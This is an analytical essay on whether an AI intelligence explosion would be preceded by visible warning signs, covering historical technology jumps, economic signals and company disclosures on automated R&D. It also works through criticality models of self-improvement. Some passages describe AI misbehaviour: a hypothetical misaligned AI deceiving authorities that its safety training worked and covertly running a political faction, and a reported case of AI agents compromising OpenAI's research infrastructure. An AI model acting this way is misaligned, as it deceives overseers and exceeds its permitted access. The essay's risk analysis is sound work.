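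Developers can also overlook ideas. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on their limitations. An idea that the field misses today might have a much bigger effect when someone finds it later, because far more computing power will be available to exploit it. The essay leaves open whether computing power magnifies new insights in this way or substitutes for them and makes progress smoother. It also mentions, in support of Christiano's view, that people can fill in for whatever an AI does badly. A program that does half of an accountant's job is therefore worth paying for, whereas a chimpanzee with half the skills needed for farming would starve.

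### How often past technologies jumped

Both sides can cite examples, so a count is more useful than another anecdote. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. The group used its own searches and public suggestions to find inventions that might have caused a jump, then looked for historical data on a suitable measure.

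They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke with it.

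Ten events caused large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor found in 1987. Nuclear weapons made the most dramatic break with the past. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power.

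The study gives very different base rates for different questions. Of the 38 trends, 32% had a large, robust jump at some point in their recorded history, but in any given year the average trend had only about a 0.1% chance of one. Such jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend. The 14% figure seems the most relevant here, because the question is whether one particular stretch of progress, from very powerful to incredibly powerful AI, will happen in a jump.

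All of these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and the group calls its result a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without selecting for jumps and found a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5%. Nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable ahead in AI, where researchers had also had sixty years to find the easy improvements. A jump right around human level is also less likely than a jump at any point in AI's development.

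*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) supports Christiano in finding that jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it did its job. None of the six trends in product performance had a large jump. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Even the atomic bomb was not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. This fits the idea that the things people really care about improve steadily, though Grace leaves open whether more direct effort makes a trend smoother.

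Some of the jumps were also predictable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete for the transatlantic speed record until they had the range to cross the ocean. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped again in 1957 with ballistic missiles. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone following the progress of rockets could have forecast that the record would jump as soon as one got across. The records for aeroplanes and rockets gave a warning that the transatlantic record did not. For AI, this suggests that a measure such as world output could jump while a measure of the underlying ability rises steadily toward a threshold.

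A jump can itself be an early signal. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check, but if the pattern is real, people who see one jump should expect further fast progress.

The study included only two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around the 2012 breakthrough of the neural network AlexNet. Neither had a jump of ten years or more. The study did not include Go, but Christiano estimated in 2021 that DeepMind's Go programs ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which would put Go at the bottom of the study's range for moderate jumps.

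Measuring jumps in years of past progress can miss an intelligence explosion, because AI is already improving fast. If AI companies made eight years of progress in six months, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but by AI Impacts' method it would be a jump of seven and a half years, which is too small to count. A low rate of century-sized jumps is good evidence against a brilliant AI appearing out of nowhere, but much weaker evidence against a takeoff that lasts a few months.

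AI Impacts has also applied a version of Christiano's test to the past, looking for times when world output doubled in n years without first doubling in 4n years. It found some, but the figures for prehistory are so rough, and growth then was so slow, that we can learn little from these cases about an industrial economy. In one period, world output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion.

### Useful AI that output statistics miss

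Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth until the end relies on regulation and slow adoption. Christiano accepts that companies are slow to adopt current AI, but he expects very powerful AI to spread quickly and AI of intermediate power to spread at an intermediate speed. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, he added that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then put a system to work, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one replaces it. Some gradualists also argue that regulation that survives when growth is 2 or 3% would not survive if it meant giving up growth of 20 or 30%, because countries that refused the technology would fall behind.

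Economic history gives the sceptics some support. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett cites a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies that affect the whole economy, such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. All of them raised output in the long run, but they may have reduced it at first because businesses had to reorganise at great expense. If AI follows this pattern, growth could be slowest when companies are doing the most to adapt to it.

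Christiano's reply works only if each generation of AI stays in use long enough to affect economic output. If better systems come out every six months, a factory owner who needs two years to install one may decide to wait. So the faster AI improves, the less of its ability appears in output at any moment. Output would therefore be least informative as an early signal before the fastest takeoffs. This does not count against the rest of Christiano's argument, because AI could improve gradually, and everyone who used it could notice, while the growth figures barely moved.

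### A point of no return before growth

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes the more basic objection that what matters for safety is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He sees no good reason to expect the AI abilities that speed up growth to be the same ones that lead to a point of no return, or to expect both effects to take equally long. Growth could speed up years before or after the point of no return, but he thinks it will probably be after.

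One reason is cost. AI can speed up the whole economy only if it does millions of jobs more cheaply than people do, and companies must also design products, build factories and displace established competitors. But a single very capable AI might be enough to run a political faction from behind the scenes, even if it cost a million dollars a day. Conquest can also be quick, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years. An AI that wanted control because its safety training had failed might not need to conquer anyone. It would only have to persuade the authorities that the training had worked, and many respected people would already be saying so.

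Kokotajlo gives other scenarios in which no AI plots anything. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems to themselves, so little of the benefit would reach the market. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer deal with the problem. Or AI might speed up research so much that before one invention affected growth, researchers had built several better ones, including one dangerous enough to cause a point of no return.

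His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for others to do much about it. Yet world output was still on its old trend. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. A forecaster in Asia or Africa who waited for growth to accelerate would have been more than a century late.

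Kokotajlo warns against leaning heavily on this precedent and says he takes Christiano's objection to it seriously. The precedent also only partly supports scepticism about warning signs. Conquest on that scale took about two centuries and was very visible to the people who saw the ships arrive and the forts go up, so there were early signals even though output was a poor one. Kokotajlo proposes judging takeoff speed by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether small disasters serve as warnings, whether the important people understand the risk, and how strange the world has become. Those conditions are harder to measure than output, but a takeoff could be slow in all of these ways while growth stayed normal.

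### Human-level AI as the alarm

One version of the gradualist argument doesn't rely on economic statistics. If AI roughly as good as people at most intellectual work exists for several years before anything far better, that AI is itself the warning. MIRI's statement *The Problem* said that AI tends to go far beyond human ability very soon after it can do a task at all. Critics objected to "very soon", and someone who defended the statement's main point conceded that history partly supported the critics. Chess programs were comparable to human players by the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become seriously superhuman, and Go programs took around eight years to go from competent play to complete dominance.

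One critic argued that a few years of human-level AI would make it obvious, especially to staff at AI companies, that something enormous was happening. Researchers could study real systems to find out when they turn against their developers. They could also put those systems to work on safety, under guard if necessary. The critic thought three such years would cut the likelihood of an AI takeover by about two thirds.

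Another defender of MIRI's position replied by imagining a city that raises a dragon. However much experience the citizens have with the baby dragon, they need to be right the first time about the adult one, because it can burn the city down. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. The analogy is a good reply to the claim that practice on weaker AI will make stronger AI safe. But the defender concedes that the citizens can see the dragon growing, and the argument about warning depends only on that.

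The greater difficulty is that "human-level" may not describe any particular moment, because AI abilities are very uneven. By November 2026 a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, as Common Dreams reported, yet Chan and colleagues' figures imply that in August about three quarters of Anthropic's R&D work still needed people to do it or supervise it closely. By the time an AI matches humans at everything, it may be far ahead of them at most things, including AI research.

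The period of human-level AI may be short, because such AI could do the research that produces its successor. In Davidson's forecast, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, significantly superhuman AI arrives within a year of AI that can do every human job. Waiting until AI can do every job would therefore leave at most a year to respond, while acting when it can do 20% of jobs would leave three or four.

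## The case that the signals exist but lie inside AI companies

An AI company can automate much of its own research while the rest of the economy carries on unchanged. If an intelligence explosion starts this way, the place to look for warning signs is inside the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for this purpose. Like the September paper by Chan and colleagues, it focuses on how much of AI R&D is done by AI systems and how much this speeds up AI progress. The two have to be measured separately, because a company could automate most of its tasks and still have to wait for people to finish the rest.

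Outsiders can see little of this because companies use new systems internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was withholding a model that appeared more powerful than its best released one. Public benchmarks are no substitute, because most of those on AI R&D test software engineering on well-defined tasks, whereas real research has vague goals, takes longer and involves other people.

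### What to measure

The most direct metric is how researchers spend their time. Software on their computers could sort each hour into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI and checking its output. A shift from doing research to directing AI systems that do it would be strong evidence of automation. But researchers' hours could also shift because the company has changed its priorities, and the software would miss any thinking they do away from their computers.

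A company could also report how it divides its computing power among training, experiments, its own AI agents and its customers. If its agents' share grows relative to its customers' share, automation is a more likely explanation than general growth. But these shares can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training because AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The computing power going to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell sharply. Such a fall raises the share going to everything else, including AI agents, even if the company has automated nothing new.

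The number of researchers is easier to find out, sometimes from LinkedIn. A fall would suggest that AI is replacing them. However, Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive while some of the work still needs people. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it needs almost no researchers, and the hiring would reassure outsiders.

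Permission lists show which actions an AI may take without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Companies have to make these decisions anyway, so writing them down takes little extra work. If a company lets AI start large training runs alone, it has probably automated a lot. But the rules may not match what people do. For example, a manager could approve every request without reading it and still satisfy a rule that requires human approval.

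A company could track the pace of progress by measuring how much computing power it needs to reach a fixed score on a test. If it needs half as much as a year ago, its efficiency has doubled. AI-driven research should produce large, sustained efficiency gains, but so might better data or larger training runs, and the metric doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't track the best score anyone achieves, which can stay at 75% while the computing power needed to score 50% falls every year.

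Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics only record automation that has already happened, so there may be much less time to act once the numbers look worrying. They also worry that one remaining human task can hide a coming acceleration. Suppose AI does everything except choose the direction of research, and progress is limited by how quickly people make that choice. The metrics would show a great deal of automation with little acceleration. If AI then took over that last task, the metrics would barely change, but progress could speed up dramatically.

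### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Both companies have voluntarily published some figures. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

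Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

A larger survey suggests that the answer depends heavily on whether people are asked about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside the big AI companies, how AI had changed both. The median reported gain in speed was threefold, but the median gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display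 of their data, which would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the survey replied, so the sample may well be unrepresentative. If Anthropic's staff were thinking about speed when they reported a fourfold gain, the gain in useful research could be much smaller.

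Anthropic's test of research judgement is more original. Its staff reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked on open-ended problems with Claude, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human's idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April.

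This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when the humans did badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Taking 64% and 20% at face value, a model would beat the human on most decisions only if more than about two thirds of the human's decisions were weak, which seems unlikely for skilled researchers. The improvement from one model to the next on the same 129 moments is more informative, though it still relies on one Claude model to judge another.

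Of Anthropic's numbers, the most relevant to an intelligence explosion is its September figure, a rise from 1% to 26% in the share of R&D work done with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues cite it from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Marina Favaro and P. Wright of Anthropic. It comes closer than lines of code to measuring whole pieces of research. But such a large rise in five months could partly reflect people learning to trust AI with work it could already do, and the figure doesn't measure the speed of research.

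OpenAI counts hours instead. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. An agent's hour is not worth the same as a researcher's. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that researchers also had far more computing power.

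The figures do not show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, behind it or level with it, because they measure different things. OpenAI's ratio means that agents put in about 76% of all working hours, whether or not anyone was supervising them. Anthropic's 26% counts only work done with little supervision.

### Why faster researchers may not bring much faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four on everything else, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The same work now takes four and a half hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as productive. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI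 expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

Computing power is another constraint. Researchers who have ideas twice as fast can't test them twice as fast on the same chips. Some AI progress also comes from training larger models on more chips, which doesn't depend much on researchers' productivity.

AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so the company didn't save four years of an engineer's time. It gained the value of the fixes, which could be much less than the enormous speed-up suggests.

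### How much uplift would double the pace

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold, which Chan and colleagues quote as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. When Anthropic presented the fourfold result from its poll in April 2026, it said it was still well short of an AI-driven doubling. It estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about fortyfold if the poll was right.

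Ryan Greenblatt disputed both numbers in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He wants uplift defined as the number X at which a company would be just as happy with its AI as with no AI and technical staff who all worked X times faster, including in meetings. This is stricter than asking how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI, because people did many of those tasks only because AI made them easy. It also differs from hiring X times as many people, since a large team working in parallel is less useful than a small one that works faster. By this definition, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's uplift was about 1.55.

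He then estimates what uplift does to progress:

speed of AI R&D = uplift^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

With computing power fixed, an uplift of 4 makes AI R&D about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to R&D and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt's own guess is that the uplift was 1.55, which implies that progress was about 1.2 times as fast.

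The exponent 0.55 is the weight of labour compared with computing power, and nobody knows it well. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Putting those values into his formula gives very different answers:

| Weight of labour | Uplift needed to double the speed of AI R&D | Uplift needed to double overall AI progress | Speed of overall progress at fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
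| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 1.3 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 times |

If labour has a weight of 0.7 and the poll was accurate, Anthropic had already passed its threshold in the spring. If the weight is 0.3, it was still far from the threshold, but a doubling would take an uplift of 21, not 40. Anthropic could still be right about the distance if its real uplift was closer to 2 than 4, because ten times 2 is 20, close to the 21 needed. Greenblatt also suggests that the poll mostly reflects people's impressions and might show 40 by the time progress has really doubled. He complains that Anthropic hadn't explained what it meant by uplift or how it reached its estimate, and he wants it to publish its reasoning or let outsiders check it privately.

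In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold increase in code to estimate the uplift in research output. His note gives his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model, research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The result stays close to 2.8 whether extra code is a good or a fairly poor substitute for other work.

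This is more than the twofold limit in the example of the researcher's day, which assumed that the researcher kept coding and other work in the old proportions. Anthropic's engineers evidently haven't done so. If every piece of research still needed a fixed amount of code, they couldn't have produced eight times as much code while their other work took as long as before. Either they have found valuable uses for the extra code or much of it is worth little.

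Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to about 2. People may also write code because coding with AI is fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5, well above Greenblatt's 1.55 for an earlier date.

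Kwa thinks AI R&D will double in speed at an uplift of about 3.5. This is consistent with Greenblatt's figure of 5.3, because Kwa applies Greenblatt's formula to research alone, while the higher figure is for overall progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. With an uplift of 2.5, the same formula makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. So Kwa, Greenblatt and Anthropic agree that the pace hadn't doubled by the middle of 2026, but they disagree about how close it was, and therefore about how much lead time the threshold would give. Greenblatt says that if he became convinced of fourfold uplift, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding from four years to about 1.3.

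Kwa also points out that the threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI, so it leaves out the effect of AI companies tripling their computing power every year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, AI R&D would be about five times as fast, but only a doubling would count towards the threshold.

### Anthropic's later risk reports

Anthropic had used a different argument in its risk report of February 2026. It said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk from automated R&D was very low. Most of the tests that might have settled the matter had become too easy for the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. METR (2026) reviewed the case in May and found that the report did not adequately support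 its conclusion. It criticised the survey's size and framing, and said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The August report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, said that the pace of progress had not yet doubled but that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company describing a doubling as a "potential early warning". Anthropic most fears a self-reinforcing process in which the effective scale of AI grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. Because a doubling is far below that level, it could give useful lead time, provided that progress doesn't accelerate too quickly from one to the other.

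The report also introduced CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that arose inside Anthropic and that its staff had already solved. Model 2, which Anthropic is keeping internal, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. On the company's index of general ability, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. He suspects the index understates the lead.

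This is some of the best evidence for looking inside companies, because a model that outsiders cannot use made a large gain on research problems and a small one on a general measure. But the evidence is thin. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers that model's score. The newer Mythos 5 also scored below Mythos Preview, so any single change from one model to the next is weak evidence.

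### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can at least test released models on research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of model ability.

Tests built from public material can also overstate a model's ability because, as Chan and colleagues warn, the answers can leak into its training data. Testers could avoid this by asking models to match a discovery that researchers have made but not yet published, but they would need a new discovery for each generation of models.

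Epoch AI's result seems to contradict one that Anthropic published in April. Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try an idea, check the score and try again. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. AI seems to be much better at research when people have already decided what counts as success, which fits OpenAI's finding that its agents do very little high-level planning.

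Epoch AI's result also fits the companies' own reports that AI still needs people's help. But it is weak evidence of how fast a company is moving, because the company's staff can supply the judgement the agents lack and may be using better models than outsiders can test.

### Who should report what

Existing rules leave most of this to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws and codes either don't cover AI R&D adequately or don't specify which indicators to report. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures on the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and how they decide to give AI systems a larger role. They also suggest collecting data on how companies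 divide R&D spending among people, experiments, and running AI systems that do research. Economists need that breakdown to estimate the returns to research effort.

Some figures would be commercially sensitive, since rivals could learn much about a company's strategy from how it divides its computing power. The March paper therefore recommends confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Totals protect secrets, but an intelligence explosion might need only one company, and totals could hide that company pulling away from the others.

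Ensuring that companies report honestly is harder. A company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, or publish only the results that make its products look good. Chan and colleagues propose outside auditors, who could run staff surveys using a common method. They also raise the possibility of placing inspectors inside AI companies, with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. METR's review of the February report shows that outsiders can find serious weaknesses even in a case a company makes voluntarily.

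OpenAI supports a legal requirement for companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by companies the same weekend OpenAI published its figures. Until public tracking is required, a company can stop publishing whenever it likes, and it would have the most reason to stop when its figures showed that it was pulling ahead.

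Even honest reports take time to publish. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15, a month before it came out. That delay would hardly matter in a three-year takeoff, but a three-week takeoff would be over before the report came out.

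## Whether a threshold can be seen before it is crossed

Figures reported by AI companies can serve as a warning only if someone knows what they would look like shortly before an intelligence explosion. If AI research behaves like Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, the figures might look unremarkable until just before the explosion.

In a pile of uranium and graphite, a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If k is 0.9, a single neutron from an outside source leads to 0.9 neutrons, then 0.81, and so on. The total, 1 + k + k² + …, is 1/(1 − k).

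| k | Total neutrons per source neutron | Inverse of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Above 1 | Grows without limit | – |

Raising k from 0.9 to 0.999, an increase of 11%, produces a hundred times as many neutrons, and raising it by another 0.2% starts a runaway reaction.

Enrico Fermi's team nevertheless predicted the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction before crossing it. They built the first pile in Chicago in November 1942, adding graphite and uranium one layer at a time and counting neutrons as they went. The count rose faster and faster, so it was hard to extrapolate, but its inverse fell towards zero. Fermi plotted the inverse, corrected for the size of the pile, against the number of layers to find where it would reach zero. The crew stopped at the 57th layer, as he had planned. On December 2 the team drew out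 the last control rod in steps. After each step the count rose and levelled off, as Fermi had predicted, until the final step, when it kept climbing. By then the neutron multiplication factor, k, was about 1.0006, and the number of neutrons was doubling roughly every two minutes.

Fermi's reactor in Chicago looked much the same on December 1, 1942, as it did on December 2, when it first sustained a chain reaction. Fermi could tell the difference because he had a neutron counter and knew from theory what to plot. He could also stop building whenever he wanted to take a reading. AI researchers have the beginnings of a theory, but their instruments are poor, and no company pauses development to take measurements.

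### An equivalent of k for AI research

The closest match to k is the reproduction number for AI research, R, which Burtsev (2026) defines in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. R is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, divided by how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. The productivity gain counts only the part that survives testing and reaches the next system. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In Burtsev's equations, when R is below 1, a small one-off gain has a total effect 1/(1 − R) times as large as it would have without feedback, which is the same formula as for neutrons.

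The threshold is not tied to a particular level of ability, and in the simplest version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R. A field can therefore advance very quickly while far below the threshold, or look ordinary when it is just past it. If R is 1.1 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, the effect of a small gain grows by at most 21% a year. That would be very hard to notice in a field where, by one common estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given ability already falls by two thirds every year.

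Burtsev thinks the change may still become detectable before the most visible acceleration if people measure whether gains in AI's research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains. But he has no empirical estimates of the quantities in his ratio, and he chose the values in his scenarios for illustration. Nobody can yet use R to work out how close we are to the threshold, as Fermi could with his.

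### Seventeen months from full automation

Chan and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They assume that AI has taken over all AI research and ask what happens next. Let A stand for the quality of a company's software and E for the amount of research labour. Their model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which software improves, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

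Once AI does all the research, labour depends on software. More efficient software lets the company run proportionally more copies of the AI, so E is proportional to A. If the improvements make the AI more capable instead of cheaper, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, though they call this potentially questionable. Replacing E with A makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1−β+λ). The growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

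Their worked example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Software quality | Quality if growth had stayed steady |
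|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 16 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 64 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.8 | 256 | 13 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 | 14 |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

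At first, an observer would find it hard to tell this path from steady growth. After eight months, software is only about 18% better than it would be under steady growth, and published estimates of the present pace range from threefold to tenfold a year. If the observer's measure of software quality could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the difference would become clear after about a year, around five months before the pace is ten times as fast. Someone inside the company who ran the same test every month would see the difference sooner, because most of the errors would be the same each time and would cancel out.

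The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and the calculation gives no estimate of how long it will take to reach that point. If the model is right, a reliable report that a company had fully automated its research would give about a year more warning than a measured acceleration would.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If r stayed at 1.39 but λ were 1, β would be 0.72, and progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. So even an exact estimate of r would leave the lead time uncertain.

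### How well anyone knows r

The estimates of r are very uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compared the growth of research effort in three areas of AI with the growth of software quality. If r is 2, for example, doubling research effort eventually quadruples software quality. The paper's central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval ran from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both included values below 1, with one running from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71.

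These differences matter enormously for lead time. The following figures use Chan and colleagues' model and keep β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| r | Length of second doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 5.4 months | Never |
| 1.07 | 4.3 months | 7 years |
| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 2.6 years |
| 1.39 | 3.4 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 2.4 months | 9 months |

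The second doubling takes about four months whether r is 1.07 or 1.2, but the time until progress is ten times as fast differs by more than four years.

The data behind the estimates are weak too. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each area as a stand-in for research effort, but ideas move between areas. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a type of connection that draws heavily on work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves that effort out.

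They also estimated r without relying on papers, using OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since 2022. Computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85 (a rate of 1.1 means tripling each year). Weighting computing power at two thirds and staff at one third, research effort grew at about 1.15, while software efficiency grew at 1.1. That puts r just under the threshold of 1, whereas all three central estimates were above it. This method has a similar flaw, because OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere.

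Chan and colleagues add that software and computing power grew together throughout the period the data cover. The estimates may therefore attribute to researchers some progress that came from greater computing power, in which case r would be lower when computing power is fixed. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could mean that r is higher.

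### Whether computing power would hold progress back

The 17-month example leaves out the limit that computing power puts on experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate the possible effect of this limit with a standard formula that gives computing power two thirds of the weight in research. Under this formula, adding labour alone has only a third of the effect, so they divide their estimates of r by three. The central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and about 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

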